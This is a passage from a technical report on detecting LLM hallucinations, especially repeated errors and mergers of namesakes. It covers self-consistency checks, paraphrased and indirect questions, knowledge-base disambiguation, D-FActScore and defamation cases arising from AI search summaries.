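The scores in the first column are high partly because nearly three quarters of the sentences were wrong. The second column is closer to Brian Hood's case, where a false statement appeared among accurate ones. SelfCheckGPT scored much lower there, and a real Wikipedia paragraph raised the score by 12 points. Some of these false statements may have recurred in the samples, in which case only an outside source could expose them. The experiment can't confirm this, because a reference text also helps in other ways, such as by supporting true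 details that the samples omit.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies of 21 relatively obscure people, who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage. GPT-4 wrote the biographies, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions.

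Semantic entropy beat two simpler methods that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was true, although one of them did slightly better when the researchers discarded the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Because the semantic entropy check used several questions for each claim, it could in principle expose errors that depend on one wording. But the researchers didn't count how many of the 45 false claims GPT-4 repeated, so the test provides little evidence about stable errors.

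On short questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and question set. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a simple probe scored 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe can also detect errors that aren't arbitrary, and infer from its lower score that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds. That inference is weak because the probe may have been poor. In later tests by Tan and colleagues, trained probes roughly matched semantic entropy on scattered errors and did much better on stable ones.

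Nucleus sampling also affects which errors can vary between answers. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, keeping only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. If the token that decides a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, no other token can be chosen, and the error appears every time. Without nucleus sampling, ten samples would all contain the error only 35% of the time.

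### The stated scope and how readers take it

Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy isn't meant to catch errors learned from false training data, systematic failures of reasoning, or deliberate deception. In a blog post about the paper, they write that a user can be "moderately confident" of ruling out a careless error but shouldn't rely on the method too much. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar says, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

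The objection is that readers take agreement as a sign of truth anyway. Tan and colleagues argue that consistency-based methods implicitly equate consistency with correctness. The medical article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an answer as "more trustworthy" when the samples agree and calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate". Answers that agree are more trustworthy on average, and the article also recommends other safeguards. But the passage doesn't mention that a model can repeat a mistake, so a clinician who relied on it would not know which errors semantic entropy misses.

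### What a filter leaves behind

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, including 60 stable errors. Of the 700 right answers, 630 are unanimous, meaning that all the samples agree. The user keeps only unanimous answers. The table adds two more invented cases, a better model and a set of questions about obscure people.

| | First model | Better model | Obscure people |
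|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 1,000 | 300 | 150 | 900 |
| Stable errors | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Unanimous right answers | 630 | 800 | 60 |
| Answers kept | 690 | 860 | 150 |
| Share of kept answers that are wrong | 8.7% | 7.0% | 60% |
| Share of errors removed | 80% | 60% | 90% |

The filter is well worth using for the first model because it cuts the error rate from 30% to 8.7% and loses only 70 right answers. The better model makes half as many errors, but its error rate after filtering is still 7.0% because the 60 stable errors remain. The example keeps the count at 60 because Tan and colleagues found that the number of stable errors stayed roughly level as models grew.

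A detector's score can also drop when the model improves. If a right answer with some disagreement looks more doubtful than a scattered error half the time, the AUROC of the unanimity test would be about 0.85 for the first model and 0.77 for the better one, only because stable errors make up a larger share of the better model's mistakes.

In the last column, the filter removes 90% of the errors, a larger share than in the other two cases, but most of the answers it keeps are wrong. Right answers were rare to begin with, so even a few stable errors outnumber them. Someone who has seen the filter work on famous subjects would have no reason to expect this.

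### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Answering twice still reduced wrong answers in the four newer models that Kalai and colleagues tested, but how well agreement between answers reveals errors depends heavily on the task. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) reran SelfCheckGPT on the GPT-3 biographies and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. With Mistral-7B judging whether samples supported each sentence, the method scored 74 out of 100 at ranking whole passages by accuracy on the biographies, but 17 on the mathematics. A version that used a small model trained to detect contradictions scored 74 on the biographies and 5 on the mathematics. One possible reason is that the same errors recurred across samples, since Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike, but the scores alone can't establish this.

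A newer set of biographies shows why a check should judge each detail separately rather than the sentence as a whole. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 18,785 words and short phrases in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, and 15% of those words and phrases were false. In one sentence, the date of birth was right and the birthplace was wrong. The share of false content rose from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six.

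They tested five scores based on token probabilities rather than repeated answers. With Llama3-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and at the best setting of the best score, only 38% of the flagged phrases were false. The models that computed the scores had not written the biographies, which probably lowered these results. Manakul and colleagues had the same problem when they used LLaMA's probabilities to judge text written by GPT-3.

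The 2026 test closest to entity conflation is in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Hu, Tong and colleagues. They paired similar scientists, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out one of them. In their illustration, the physicist did not formulate special relativity, so the answer must be Enrico Fermi, not Albert Einstein. Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%.

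Hu and colleagues also asked about the facts one at a time, and the models often answered correctly even when they had chosen the wrong scientist. They explain the wrong choices by a common association outweighing the deciding fact, much like overshadowing. The original questions force a choice between two names, and the scientists are not obscure, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a question about a forgotten botanist. But it does show that separate questions about the facts can reveal when a model's first answer contradicts its other answers.

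### Rewording the question

The simplest way to change a question is to paraphrase it. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one that studied overshadowing) had a model write ten paraphrases of each question and check that they meant the same thing. The model answered each paraphrase once, and the score was the share of those answers that disagreed with the original answer. When asked "Is 3691 a prime number?", ChatGPT wrongly said no every time and invented factors. But it correctly said yes when asked whether 3691 could be divided only by 1 and itself.

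The team tested this on 500 questions about prime numbers and 500 about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. For each question, they supplied a false answer and measured how often GPT-3.5's own answers revealed that it was false.

| | Prime numbers | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged by ten samples of the same question | 48% | 30% |
| False answers flagged by ten paraphrases | 93% | 97% |

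With the original wording, GPT-3.5 agreed with the false answer in at least half its samples on about 52% of the prime number questions and 70% of the senator questions. Paraphrasing the questions removed nearly all of that agreement. The effect was weaker for GPT-4 on the senator questions, where paraphrasing raised the share flagged from 18% to 62%.

These results are less general than they look. Every number in the set was prime, so a model that answered "prime" to every paraphrased question would contradict every false answer and so expose it. It would also contradict correct answers about numbers that are not prime, but the set contained no such numbers. The senator questions were one-sided in the same way, because the right answer was always no.

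On two sets of 250 open questions, where the model wrote its own wrong answers, paraphrasing raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 and from 0.71 to 0.77. This is better evidence for ordinary use, but the gain is much smaller. The results don't separate stable errors from scattered ones, so some of the improvement may come from errors that simple resampling nearly caught. Adding a second model helped on one set but not consistently on the other, and agreement between models has its own problems.

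Paraphrasing a question can also make right answers disagree. In the first invented model, 60 wrong and 630 right answers were unanimous. The table shows what happens if paraphrasing ends the agreement for some of each.

| Wrong answers that break | Right answers that break | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 30% | 10.9% |

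Comparing answers to paraphrased questions helps only if wrong answers change more readily than right ones. For an obscure person, the right answer may also change easily. If a botanist's birthplace appeared in two sentences of the training text, the model might fail to retrieve it when a question was worded differently from both, yet give a default answer such as "Bruges" to every paraphrase.

### Indirect questions

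Another approach is to ask a follow-up question that the model should be able to answer if its first answer is right. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on computer science books and articles. The researchers had six models suggest 1,000 titles each and used exact-match web searches to decide which were real. GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%.

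A direct check asks the model ten times whether the title exists and counts the "yes" answers. An indirect check asks three times who wrote it and measures how much the author lists overlap. The reasoning is that invented "yes" answers match easily because there are only two possible replies, whereas invented author lists should rarely match.

The indirect check was more accurate than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. For GPT-4, the two kinds were about equally accurate, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the indirect check and 0.89 for the best direct one. Combining the two kinds worked best for every model, but neither kind worked well for the smallest Llama models or GPT-3. Agrawal and colleagues call the methods only partially reliable and too expensive to be practical.

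Checking whether a model's answers agree can fail when the model conflates titles. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three replies, attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many other invented titles also combined real ones. The check is most likely to fail on these titles because the model can consistently name the real work's authors.

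The check can also make a real paper look invented. A model may produce the title of an obscure paper without having learned who wrote it, and the author lists will then differ between answers, as they would for an invented paper. Indirect questions measure how much the model has learned about a subject. This helps when the subject may not exist, but much less when a real person has been given one false attribute. Hood said that many of the names, times and places in ChatGPT's account were right, so questions about his career could have produced consistent, accurate answers without casting any doubt on the false prison sentence.

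### From the attribute back to the entity

A reversed question tests the false link itself. Someone checking the claim about Hood could have asked ChatGPT who went to prison over the banknote bribery. An answer that left him out would have contradicted the earlier one. Similarly, after a model names the botanist who first described a particular plant, a user could ask who first described that plant.

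Hu and colleagues come close to testing this in an experiment where they ask for a name from a description and then check facts about each name. But they used the contradictions to diagnose why models fail, and did not measure how well contradictions separate wrong answers from right ones.

Reversing the question works only for attributes that one or a few entities have. Many botanists were born in Bruges, so a list that omits Jan Peeters doesn't show that he was born elsewhere. A model may also fail to name him when asked about the town because it learned the fact only from sentences that start with his name. For obscure people, the answers to reversed questions would probably contradict many true answers as well as false ones.

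### Which repeated errors should break

Whether changing the question helps depends on why the error repeats. The table gives the expected result for each cause and any relevant experiments.

| Why the error repeats | Paraphrase that keeps the name | Indirect or reversed question | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer depends on the wording | Should break it | Should usually break it | SAC3, on prime numbers and senators |
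| A default for many obscure subjects | Breaks it only if the default depends on the wording | Should break it | None on obscure people |
| A clue in the name | Should not break it | Breaks it only for details that the clue does not suggest | None |
| A better-known entity | Should rarely break it | Breaks it if the new question separates the two entities | One stable failure in Agrawal and colleagues; contradictions in Hu and colleagues |
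| A false statement in the training text | Should not break it if the model learned it well | Breaks it only if other text in training contradicts it | None |

The first row covers the errors with the best evidence, but it isn't one of the main explanations for repeated mistakes about obscure entities. Wang and colleagues tied an answer to one phrasing in their synthetic data, and their perplexity detector failed as the tie grew stronger. Paraphrasing would probably have exposed those answers, but they didn't try it.

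When a wrong answer is inferred from a person's surname, every paraphrase that includes the surname can prompt the same error. If a model infers from the name Petkov that a Canadian was born in Sofia, it will probably infer the same when asked for his native city. It may also give Bulgarian as his first language, so even an indirect question could seem to confirm the mistake. Replacing the surname with a description removes the clue, but the test is useful only if the model can identify him from the description.

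Overshadowing by a namesake is less clear-cut, because small changes in wording can affect how much weight the model gives to "botanist". A question about the person's profession might produce "cyclist", which would reveal the merger. But if the question repeats that he was a botanist, the answer could keep that detail and still give the cyclist's home town.

A well-learned falsehood should be the hardest to expose by questioning. If the only catalogue entry for the botanist has the wrong birthplace, the model has learned nothing that contradicts it, and its answers about other details in the entry could all be correct. Snoswell and colleagues tested only with text from the original papers, so their results don't show whether "vegetative electron microscopy" would still appear if the wording changed.

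## Whether specifying or looking up the entity prevents mergers

Users can reduce mergers by specifying which Jan Peeters they mean, but this helps only if the model knows something about that person. Software can also reduce them by fetching documents about Jan Peeters and having the model answer from those, but a search for the name can return pages about several people. Paraphrasing the question leaves the name as ambiguous as before.

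### Adding a description to the name

If a model has learned about both the botanist and the cyclist, adding "the botanist" to the question should help unless the cyclist overshadows the botanist. If it has learned only about the cyclist, the best it can do is decline to answer.

Tests of ambiguous names, such as *To Know or Not To Know*, mostly cover well-known bearers. The largest test that includes obscure bearers comes from a database called GPTKB 2.0, which consists entirely of statements by a language model. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, describe how they built it. (This is not the team that tested models on pairs of similar scientists.)

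Researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the entities it had mentioned, and so on. After 70 days and $6,992 in fees, they had collected 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million entities. Each statement is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "Mathieu Amalric, notable work, Munich".

Earlier databases of this kind mostly used the name itself to identify an entity, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* would share an entry. In GPTKB 2.0 each entity has its own number and a one-sentence description. The software works in five steps:

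1. It gives GPT-5.1 an entity's name and description and asks for facts about it.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the object of each triple is a named entity. For example, "01099" is a postcode in a triple about Dresden but a band in a triple about one of its members.
3. For each named entity, the software finds the five existing entries with the most similar names. GPT-5-mini reads the triple and the five descriptions, then chooses a match, answers that none fits, or answers that it is unsure.
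4. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, using the triple as a guide.
5. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of up to five entries that have exactly the same name, and again chooses a match or none.

The last step is needed for names that very many entities share. The database has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", so the right one may not be among the five that step 3 finds.

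GPTKB 2.0 keeps separate 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names, or about three per name. In a smaller comparison, Hu and colleagues built two databases about ancient Babylon. The one that relied on names without descriptions merged the city of Paris with the Trojan prince, and several people called Zechariah with one another.

### How often GPTKB 2.0 merges the wrong entities

Hu and colleagues checked 100 examples of each kind of decision by hand.

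| Decision | What they checked | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a mention with an entry of the same name | Whether both refer to the same thing | 98 |
| Merge a mention with an entry of a different name | Whether both refer to the same thing | 91 |
| Keep two entries with the same name apart | Whether they really are different things | 100 |
| Keep an entry apart from those with similar names | Whether any of the 20 nearest entries is a duplicate | 95 |

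Only the first row measures the conflation of namesakes. One of its errors began with the triple "Guidobaldo II della Rovere, influenced by, Eleonora Gonzaga". Guidobaldo was a duke of Urbino, and this Eleonora was his mother, who lived from 1493 to 1550. The software linked her to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who married the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II in 1622. The existing entry described the later Eleonora as the wife of Ferdinand II, so the information needed to reject the match was available. The relation "influenced by" may have been too vague, since it doesn't indicate that Eleonora was Guidobaldo's mother.

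As the paper describes the steps, the second check, step 5, couldn't have corrected this mistake, because it examines only mentions that step 3 has already judged to be new. But when Hu and colleagues tested a version without this check, it wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities with existing ones, and they wrote that the check could have caught those errors. The check more clearly prevents duplicates, since without it, 22 of 100 correctly merged entities had a duplicate elsewhere in the database.

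The 98% figure also doesn't measure accuracy on ambiguous names. Hu and colleagues sampled from all merges between identical names, and many of those names belong to only one entity in the database, so there was nothing to confuse. If 10 of the 100 sampled merges involved a name shared by several entities, both errors would fall among those 10, and the error rate for ambiguous names would be 20%. The paper doesn't report the real proportion. Even for all merges together, 2 errors in 100 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 7%.

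About 15.8 million triples have an entity as their object, and the software created 1.6 million entries, so it must have linked roughly 14 million mentions to entries that already existed. Even a 2% error rate would make about 280,000 of those links wrong.

The choice of model matters a good deal. Before the main run, Hu and colleagues gave three models 100 matching decisions, half of which required a new entry. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini each got 99 right. GPT-5-nano, the smallest, got 86 right and wrongly merged 10 of the 50 new entities with existing ones. Newer and larger models can separate namesakes well when they receive a short list of candidates with a description of each. A user who types only a name into a chatbot does not provide such a list.

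### What a description can and cannot supply

A description also makes a statement easier to check. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), a second paper on the database, reports that a language model with web search judged 92.8% of 1,000 sampled triples true when it saw the description of each subject. Without the descriptions, it judged 80.0% true, and the share it called false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

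Some of the statements in that gap are probably true of one person with a given name and false of another, so a judge who sees only the name may check the wrong person. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions as well as the statements, and Hu and colleagues warn that a description can bias the judge. If the model had mistakenly described the botanist Jan Peeters as a cyclist, the statement that he won a race would look more plausible. Human evaluators, who also saw the descriptions, judged 94.5% of 200 triples true.

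A precise description doesn't guarantee that the person exists, either. GPTKB 2.0 contains a John Martin who supposedly represented South Carolina in the Continental Congress. Human evaluators rated him "plausible", meaning he is likely to be real but they couldn't confirm it. Unverifiable entries are slightly more common among obscure entities. In a sample, 36.8% of the entries had no counterpart in Wikidata, and evaluators could verify 90.5% of these, compared with 96% of entries overall.

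Hu and colleagues didn't ask for facts about the same namesakes with and without a description, so their results don't show how many errors a description prevents. The 41,275 shared names would make a good test set for that comparison, which can also reveal overshadowing by a namesake.

### Looking up a name with several bearers

Retrieval can supply a fact the model never learned, but only if the software finds documents about the right person. Chiang and Lee tested this on five models from 2023 in an experiment with shared names. The scores are for old systems, but the way the mergers arose is still instructive.

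For each of the 500 names, a search program took the query "Tell me a bio of [name]" and returned five 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model had to write a biography using only those passages and cite them. Chiang and Lee left the article titles in the model's input, and the titles showed that one passage came from "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" and another from an article about a different Dick Hanley.

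They estimate that the five passages covered an average of 2.2 people with the name. The average name belonged to 4.6 people, so more than half were typically missing. Someone looking for one of the missing people would have received a well-sourced biography of somebody else. Adding a description to the search request might have retrieved the right article, but the experiment deliberately left the names ambiguous.

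The resulting biographies fell into three types. Some described one person. Others described several people and made clear that they were different, such as one that covered a leader of the Mormon church and a Pennsylvania congressman, both called Joseph F. Smith, in separate parts of the paragraph. The third type combined facts about several people as if they were one person, as in the biography of John Hemming.

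### Two ways to score the same paragraph

FActScore treats all three types alike. For a paragraph $y$ with a list of claims $A_y$ and a source $C$, here Wikipedia, it is

$$\mathrm{FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the claim has support and 0 otherwise. A claim such as "Dick Hanley died on 16 December 1970" has support, because a man of that name did die on that day. Outside its paragraph, nothing in the claim indicates that the paragraph was about a swimmer.

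D-FActScore restores that information. It first sorts the claims into groups $A_{y,1}, A_{y,2}, \dots$, where each group contains the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group, $C_i^*$, and checks the whole group against that article alone:

$$\mathrm{D\text{-}FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\,\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*].$$

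The Hemming paragraph shows the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that it makes seven claims: that John Hemming is a historian of the Incas, was born in 1935, was born in Vancouver, had a journalist for a mother, grew up in England, attended Clapham Grammar School and took a physics degree at Oxford. Wikipedia supports all seven, so the FActScore is $7/7$, or 100%.

A reader would take all seven claims to be about one man, so they form one group. The historian's article fits best and supports the first five claims. The school belongs to a second John Hemming and the degree to a third. The D-FActScore is therefore $5/7$, or 71%, which matches the published score.

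The Joseph F. Smith paragraph scores 87% on both measures. Its claims form two groups, each checked against its own article, so covering two men doesn't by itself lower the score.

D-FActScore measures the share of claims that are correct, which is a poor guide to the harm that misplaced claims do. A biography with twenty claims scores 95% if its only error is a criminal conviction that belongs to a namesake.

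### What happened in 2023

Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns compare how many people each biography appears to describe with how many it actually draws on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
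| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure and lower on the second. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, but was worse at recognising whom the passages described. ChatGPT usually wrote separate accounts of the people it found, but its score still fell by 6.2 points, so this did not eliminate the mistakes.

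An automatic version of the test covered all 500 names and all five models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 86.4 on D-FActScore, barely above the 13-billion-parameter version's 86.0. Showing the models two examples with ambiguous names didn't reliably help, perhaps because each example answer covered only one person with the name. The automatic scores were up to 8 points higher than human scores for the same paragraphs, so the automatic test probably underestimated how much the models mixed facts about different people.

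Fame had surprisingly little effect on which person the model wrote about. When the passages covered several people but the model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most Wikipedia page views in 45% to 55% of cases, while a random choice between two people would give 50%. This suggests that retrieval weakens the advantage a famous person has when a model answers from memory, at least if the passages include the obscure namesake's article.

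Wikipedia was also an easy source because its editors had already given each person a separate article. Chiang and Lee point out that someone without an article, such as a doctoral student, may have a LinkedIn page and several publication pages under a name that others share. Before the model wrote anything, software would have to work out which pages belong to the same person, for example by following links from the student's own website. This would be similar to how GPTKB 2.0 matches mentions to entries. Neither paper tests this combination of matching pages and then writing from them.

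### Why asking again may not help

When a model answers from memory, its samples vary because more than one next word has some probability. With retrieval, some of the error comes from the documents, which don't change between samples. Suppose a model is given the five passages about Dick Hanley and, at temperature 1, attaches the other man's date of death to the swimmer with probability 0.95. Ten samples would then all contain the merger 60% of the time at temperature 1 and 97% of the time at temperature 0.5.

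These probabilities are invented, because Chiang and Lee scored one biography per name and setting and didn't measure whether mergers recur. A merger could also vary between attempts if the model combined different passages each time. But several other checks would share the weakness of resampling. A second model that reads the same passages may combine them in the same way, as four of the five models in the experiment tended to do. Checking the citations doesn't help either, because Chiang and Lee show that a paragraph can cite every claim perfectly and still mislead.

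Changing the documents is a better test than changing the random choices. A program could extract the person's date of birth, profession and home town from each document separately and compare them. Different dates of birth would suggest either an error in one document or two people. The program could then discard the pages about the wrong person and write the biography again. This would catch the Hemming merger only if the pages gave such details, and pages about obscure people often don't.

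### Search summaries that merged two people

Search engines now use language models to summarize the pages they find, and place the summaries above the results. The best-documented merger in such a summary concerns Jeffery Battle, a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor. In 2023 he sued Microsoft because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled slightly differently and who was convicted of trying to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

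Eugene Volokh, a law professor, ran the search himself and described the result in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*. Bing's summary gave accurate facts about one man, a professor, and then continued with "However, Battle was sentenced". The word "However" joined true accounts of two men into a false account of one. Volokh knew of no other website that connected them, so Bing had probably created the link itself. He wrote that the merger appeared "at least sometimes", which is not enough to call it stable.

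*AI and your business libel risks*, an article by the law firm BCLP, quotes the complaint's allegation that the summary linked to the Wikipedia page of Jeffrey Leon Battle. A reader who followed the link would have found support for the conviction, and only a careful reader would have noticed the different spelling of the name. In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argued that an ordinary list of search results might have led the reader to realise that there were two men.

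No court has decided whether the summary was defamatory. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Battle had accepted Microsoft account terms that sent disputes about Bing to arbitration, a private process outside the courts. On 23 October 2024 the judge ordered arbitration and put the case on hold. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, another law firm's article, reports that Battle had sought $25 million and that the court's records did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

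A similar merger led the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Canada, to cancel a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025, after it read online that he had convictions for sexual assault and internet luring. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that Google's AI-generated summary had combined his biography with that of another man with the same last name, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologised to MacIsaac.

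The two men may share only a surname, which makes this a looser match than the Battle case. It is also unclear how often the error appeared. Google's spokesperson called the summaries "dynamic and frequently changing", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. MacIsaac filed a claim for at least $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended it with a notice on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so this case produced no ruling either.

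News coverage of the mistake seems to have changed what the search engine retrieves. Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) found that summaries about MacIsaac now mentioned the removed errors, and that a search for the other man's offences returned a warning about the false link. Retrieval can therefore correct a merger when a page explicitly states that the two people are different, but few obscure people will have such a page.

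A third case is better evidence of repetition than of a merger. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that Google's summaries repeatedly described him as a criminal serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists statements that his complaint dates to May 2025, June 2026 and later. He says some appeared long after he told Google they were wrong. One attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, but the complaint says the article made no such claim. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, but Keene has not proved the allegations.

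The account mentions no namesake whose sentence Google could have attributed to Keene. As with Brian Hood, the summaries may have attributed to Keene something that happened to another person in the same story. Keene's complaint covers about 16 months. The pages Google found probably changed in that time, so a claim that kept returning is unlikely to be a chance result of one search. The complaint doesn't show how often the same search gave a correct answer.
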